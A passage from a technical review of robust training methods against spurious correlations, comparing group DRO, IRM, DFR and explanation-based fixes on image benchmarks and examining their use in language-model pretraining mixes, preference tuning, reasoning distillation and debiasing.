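The other three methods use explanations of the network's behaviour. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that represents the spurious feature, then removes that direction. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

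These are the worst-group accuracies with true group labels, which CFKD does not use:

| Task | Before | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
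| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **Mean** | **22.3%** | **48.4%** | **35.8%** | **63.4%** | **60.5%** | **47.9%** |

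Group DRO more than doubled the mean and matched P-ClArC. The explanation-based methods look better on average accuracy over the four groups, which Delzer and Bender used to choose most of the models. Its mean rose from 64.7% to 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD.

CFKD, however, had a different kind of help, from a teacher network that was trained on balanced data and stood in for a human expert. CFKD also needed the most compute to run.

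Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to infer group labels. It maps what the network relied on in each image and clusters similar maps. Automatic clustering rarely worked, so they mostly drew the clusters by hand. Even so, they got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, where SpRAy often sorted the pictures by background colour instead of gender.

On the other five datasets, worst-group accuracy changed as follows when inferred labels replaced true ones:

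| Task | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8% → 5.0% | 50.3% → 49.0% | 37.3% → 39.7% | 53.6% → 75.2% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0% → 45.2% | 58.8% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 32.2% | 81.0% → 73.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1% → 18.8% | 4.8% → 40.8% | 27.6% → 34.6% | 32.6% → 12.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5% → 57.5% | 75.6% → 38.6% | 65.3% → 32.2% | 54.9% → 34.7% |
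| Follicles | 70.8% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 59.3% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 45.8% |
| **Mean** | **44.0% → 38.6%** | **51.2% → 48.7%** | **52.0% → 41.1%** | **57.8% → 48.4%** |

Inferred labels lowered the mean for all four methods, but label errors can't explain every change. On Squares, the inferred labels were almost perfect, yet P-ClArC lost 31 points on one version and RR-ClArC gained 22 on the other. On Smiling, group DRO gained 36 points even though only 20% of the images in one inferred rare group belonged in it.

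Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to tuning with only two validation images in each smallest group, except on Follicles. A model that is right on half of a rare group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If a search tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is over 99%.

In one search on asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation data when applied after the first layer, but best on the test data when applied after the sixth. Wrong labels in the validation set made it even harder to choose a good model. On Smiling with inferred labels, the RR-ClArC model that ranked twelfth in validation would have come close to the result with true labels, so the wrong labels did more harm in choosing a model than in training one. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to tune, so their results depended less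 on a lucky choice.

### Newer ways to infer groups

Two recent methods look for rare groups in a network's features instead of its errors. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute the average features of each class and pick out examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. They treat these examples as the minority and compute a new average that gives equal weight to the minority and the rest of the class. The method then learns to shrink the features that differ from this average, and retrains the classifier. It finds the groups without group labels, and they report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

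In their simple model with two classes, this split is exactly right if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and B is its strength relative to the core feature. At ρ = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the core one, but at ρ = 0.6 it has to be more than twice as strong. The method therefore assumes that the stronger feature is the spurious one. By Lin and colleagues' argument, it should fail when the core feature is stronger.

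*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure to split the training data into two equal environments, then trains with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. After training, it still uses validation data with group labels, both to refit the last layer of several saved networks and to select the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data. This gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments.

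Those labels seem to matter more than the inferred environments. In a test on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 78.9% with the standard method, 73.0% without the invariance penalty and 69.0% when a separate, fixed network supplied the split. After refitting, the three scores were 90.3%, 90.7% and 90.6%.

Labelled validation groups are not always essential. Wang and colleagues list published results for group DRO combined with XRM, a method that infers groups without any group labels. The combination reached 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.2% on CivilComments, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 70.0% for group DRO with true labels. But on these benchmarks, the feature that ERM relies on too heavily is known to be the spurious one, which may not be the case on a new dataset.

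## Do these objectives help large language models?

There is little evidence that either objective beats simpler methods on large language models. Group DRO produced a better mix of pretraining text than a hand-picked one, but simple rules did better in later comparisons. In fine-tuning, IRM scored two or three points higher than standard training, but using balanced or more varied data led to larger gains.

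### What changes with language models

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so the label can be any token rather than one of a few classes such as "landbird" and "waterbird". There are too many combinations of label and spurious feature to list, so researchers usually group the data by the source of the text or by the people who rated the answers.

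Large language models rarely fit their training data perfectly, because pretraining often uses each text only once or a few times and even an ideal model could not be certain of the next word. The loss stays well above zero in every group, so group DRO's weights keep affecting the gradient, unlike in an image network that has memorised its training set. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still lead to memorisation, which leaves the weights with little effect.

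Another problem is that some kinds of text are inherently harder to predict, so even the best possible model would have a higher loss on them. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 on poetry, where the lowest achievable loss is 3.9, and 1.5 on code, where the lowest is 1.0. Ordinary group DRO gives more weight to poetry, although the loss on code could fall five times as far.

### Choosing the mix of pretraining text

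Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, avoid this problem by comparing two small models:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mix of domains, such as Wikipedia, code and web pages.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. Each domain is a group, and its loss is replaced by its excess loss, the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
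3. Average the domain weights over the whole of step 2.
4. Draw a new training set with these weights and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

After each update in step 2, DoReMi mixes 0.1% of a uniform distribution into the domain weights so that no domain's weight falls to zero. It uses group DRO only to choose the data mixture, and trains the final model with ERM.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for one with 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's default mix. The model trained on the new mix matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The two small models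 added only 8% to the computation.

Predictions improved in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and the most random texts need few examples, and that extra training on other texts also improves predictions on them.

The table shows how well the group DRO proxy itself predicts text, measured by log-perplexity, the average loss per token (lower is better).

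| Training | 280M parameters, average | 280M, worst domain | 1B parameters, average | 1B, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, default mix | 2.32 | 2.39 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.27 | 2.33 | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| ERM, DoReMi's mix | 2.13 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 1.92 |

At a billion parameters, group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst domain. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because it reweights the loss instead of resampling the data. Running group DRO on a bigger model also does not necessarily give better domain weights, since the larger proxy favoured a different collection of web text and its mix helped the 8-billion-parameter model less than the smaller proxy's did.

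### Simple rules against DoReMi

The Pile's default mix was a weak baseline. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with giving every domain an equal share, which needs no extra training runs. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, averaged over the domains. DoReMi had lower (better) perplexity on three combinations, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. On the other three, its perplexity was higher by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points. In the last case, equal shares gave a perplexity of 41.6.

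Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to how each method estimates a domain's contribution. DoReMi raises a domain's weight according to its own excess loss, without accounting for how training on that domain affects the others. Yet Xie and colleagues attribute part of DoReMi's success to this transfer between domains.

A larger comparison also favoured a simple rule. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) reimplemented nine methods and trained models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. They gave DoReMi three different starting mixes. UniMax uses only the size of each domain, and makes the shares as equal as possible while limiting how often any text repeats. It outperformed DoReMi and the other baselines when either computation or data was scarce.

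DoReMi did better in *DataFlex* (2026), which compared it with training on the data in its natural proportions. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, DoReMi lowered log-perplexity from 3.409 to 3.358, which is about 5% lower perplexity. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, rose from 25.17% to 25.62%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the MMLU gain is not useful evidence.

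Another objection is the amount of computation required. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that DoReMi uses more than 87 times as much computation as that method and that DoReMi's weights fluctuate during training.

DoReMi can improve on a poor data mix, but there is no good reason to prefer it to an equal split with a limit on repetition. These experiments measure general performance and do not test whether a model relies less on spurious features.

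### Protecting the worst-served raters

Developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. If most raters come from one group, the average loss mainly reflects that group's preferences.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to this problem. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method.) Let π be the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy of the starting model. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, define

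h = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

This measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, minimises the average of −log σ(βh), where σ turns a number into a probability and β is a setting. The robust version minimises the highest group average:

minimise max_g E_g[−log σ(βh)] over π

Each training step draws one preference pair at random, then updates the group weights and the model as in ordinary group DRO, with a correction for the group's size. The prompt includes the group's name, so the model can learn a different answer for each group and doesn't have to find a single compromise between groups that disagree. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the method converges for suitable convex losses, which covers fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model.

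"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" tests a group-weighted training method with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most popular one in each country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. Over five runs, the method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-served country compared with the same method without group weights, and narrowed the gap between countries. Because the preferred answers reflect majority opinion in each country, the result doesn't show that the method protects minorities within a country.

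The two countries whose weights rose were those on which the model did worst before preference training. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these two are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting the countries equally would have reduced its influence. Adapting the weights to the loss could do better than equal weighting in this case.

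Ramesh and colleagues compared their robust method with size-based reweighting only on synthetic data. The robust method did best there, but by a smaller margin when the groups differed only in size. They say it offers little advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty. It may also lower average performance, so they propose a setting that balances average performance against worst-group performance.

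### A penalty for rewards based on length

Many developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters will choose, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model may learn that raters tend to choose longer answers or bulleted lists, whatever their content.

The IRMv1 penalty applies quite directly to reward models, which usually give the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward. The penalty measures whether scaling all the reward differences up or down would reduce the loss in any environment.

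Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the time in one batch of ratings and 90% in another. If the reward depends only on which answer is longer, the best difference in reward between the two answers is log 4 = 1.39 in the first batch and log 9 = 2.20 in the second. No single difference is best for both batches, so the penalty is positive. If the reward instead depends on a measure of quality that picks the winner 75% of the time in both batches, the best difference is 1.10 in each, so the penalty is zero.

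This works only if the preference for length varies more between batches than the preference for quality. Length passes the test if all raters favour longer answers equally, and quality fails it if one batch has more careful raters than the other.

### Invariant gradients for reasoning

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, tested invariance penalties on a generative language model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, on reasoning written by a stronger model, GPT-4.5. Their own method first has GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem as four problems with the same logical structure, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. It then computes a separate gradient for each version and shrinks the update wherever the four disagree:

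update = average gradient × exp(−0.5 × V)

V is the variance of the four gradients for one weight in the network. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the update is 1. If they are 4, −2, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but V is 6.5 and the update falls to 0.04.

The table gives accuracy on unfamiliar domains for three reasoning benchmarks. The "no mask" experiment trained on all four versions but simply averaged their gradients.

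| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| Four versions, no mask | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Four versions with mask | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

The "no mask" row shows standard training on data balanced across the four domains, which beats both IRM and V-REx by at least five points. The ERM baseline apparently didn't use this data, since it scored about the same as a version trained on a single domain (65.8% on ARB). So about 10 of the 14.3 points that the full method gained on ARB came from this data.

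The mask also depends on matching the problems correctly. With randomly paired problems, accuracy on ARB was 73.6%, lower than without any mask. Randomly paired problems differ in logic as well as subject, so disagreement between their gradients no longer indicates a shortcut.

There are reasons to doubt even the remaining four points. The gradient for a single weight in a large network is usually tiny, and neither the formula nor the published algorithm rescales it. If the gradients were around 0.001, the mask would differ from 1 by less than a millionth and do almost nothing. The paper also reports a score for GPT-4.5 that requires the model's internal activations, which OpenAI does not release.

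In one of the paper's checks, accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2% when versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test sets. Whatever the merits of the method, anyone who tests on rewritten problems should therefore keep all versions of a problem in the same set.

### When the source of a text predicts the label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* provides a fairer comparison, with tuned standard training and balanced data, although it covers only text classification. Its three datasets are clinical notes labelled for drug abuse, hospital notes labelled for whether the patient died, and posts labelled for hate speech. Each dataset combines two sources. In training, both labels and both sources are equally common overall, but 80% of the examples from one source are positive, compared with 20% from the other. The main test reverses these rates, so the accuracy of a classifier that recognises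 only the source falls from 80% to 20%.

Each method got 16 random settings per dataset. The researchers chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data and repeated it with five random seeds. These are the worst-group accuracies on the reversed test:

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
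| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Oversampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Undersampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Removing the correlation from the training data gained seven or eight points on average, while IRM gained two and group DRO gained nothing. IRM's lead over ERM was within the error bars on every dataset. Balancing the data by undersampling did not solve the problem either, as the worst group was still below 50% on mortality.

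The choice of groups may explain group DRO's result. The toolkit extends DomainBed, which uses environments as groups. If the groups here are the two sources, a classifier that recognises only the source is right 80% of the time in both, and reweighting the sources does not change that.

IRM has a different problem if the sources are its environments. Suppose a phrase identifies the correct label 90% of the time in both sources. When the phrase points to the positive label, that label is correct 97% of the time in the source where positives are common, but only 69% of the time in the other. The phrase therefore fails IRM's test, even though a robust classifier should use it. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because its labels are equally common in every environment.

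ERM's accuracy on the reversed test never came close to its accuracy on the original mix at any point in training, so a better stopping point would not have closed the gap. But worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' positive rates, with a straight line explaining 86% to 97% of the variation. A user who knows the sources can therefore resample the test data at several ratios and estimate how far accuracy would fall if the ratio changed in future.

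### Reducing stereotypes

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (*Robust Debias*, 2026) used robust optimisation to make language models less likely to prefer stereotypes. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models to fill in missing words in sentences about gender, race and religion. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a second network to sort the sentences into groups, giving extra weight to less common demographics, and trains on the largest losses within those groups.

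The table shows how often each model preferred a stereotypical completion to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal is 50%.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.15% | 65.13% | 59.15% | 62.35% |
| Group DRO | 59.75% | 58.61% | 58.76% | 60.59% |
| Inferred groups, no demographic weights | 53.32% | 55.18% | 54.65% | 56.63% |
| RobustDebias | 52.25% | 54.91% | 53.78% | 55.92% |

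Most of the improvement came from an existing method that infers groups and trains on large losses. The demographic weights added about one point or less.

The results in the group DRO row may not come from group DRO. The paper's formula weights each group's loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average loss. If the code follows that formula, the 6.5-point difference from ERM on RoBERTa is due to chance or some other change in the set-up.

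The ERM baseline was not well tuned either, since Gandhi and colleagues took the learning rates from the papers that introduced the models. They also did not compare with training on balanced data. A natural baseline would pair each sentence with its counterpart, such as "he is a doctor" with "she is a doctor". The paper describes this technique but leaves it out of the comparison. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether the results come from one run or an average of five.

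### Does scale make the objectives unnecessary?

Stronger pretrained models often do better on rare groups without a special objective, but size is only part of the reason. In Izmailov and colleagues' results on MultiNLI, the smaller DeBERTa-Base, which has a newer design and training method, clearly beat BERT-Large.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning. On their four benchmarks, GPT-4.5's accuracy was about 3 points lower on unfamiliar domains than on familiar ones. The gap for LLaMA-2-7B was about 9 points with ERM and 4 with their method. But GPT-4.5 differs from LLaMA-2-7B in far more than size, and domains that were new to the fine-tuned model may not have been new to GPT-4.5.

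The same uncertainty affects models trained on images and text from across the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warned that the training data for these models may already cover the supposedly unfamiliar test. Cooke and colleagues' tests of X-ray foundation models also suggest that broad pretraining doesn't remove every shortcut.
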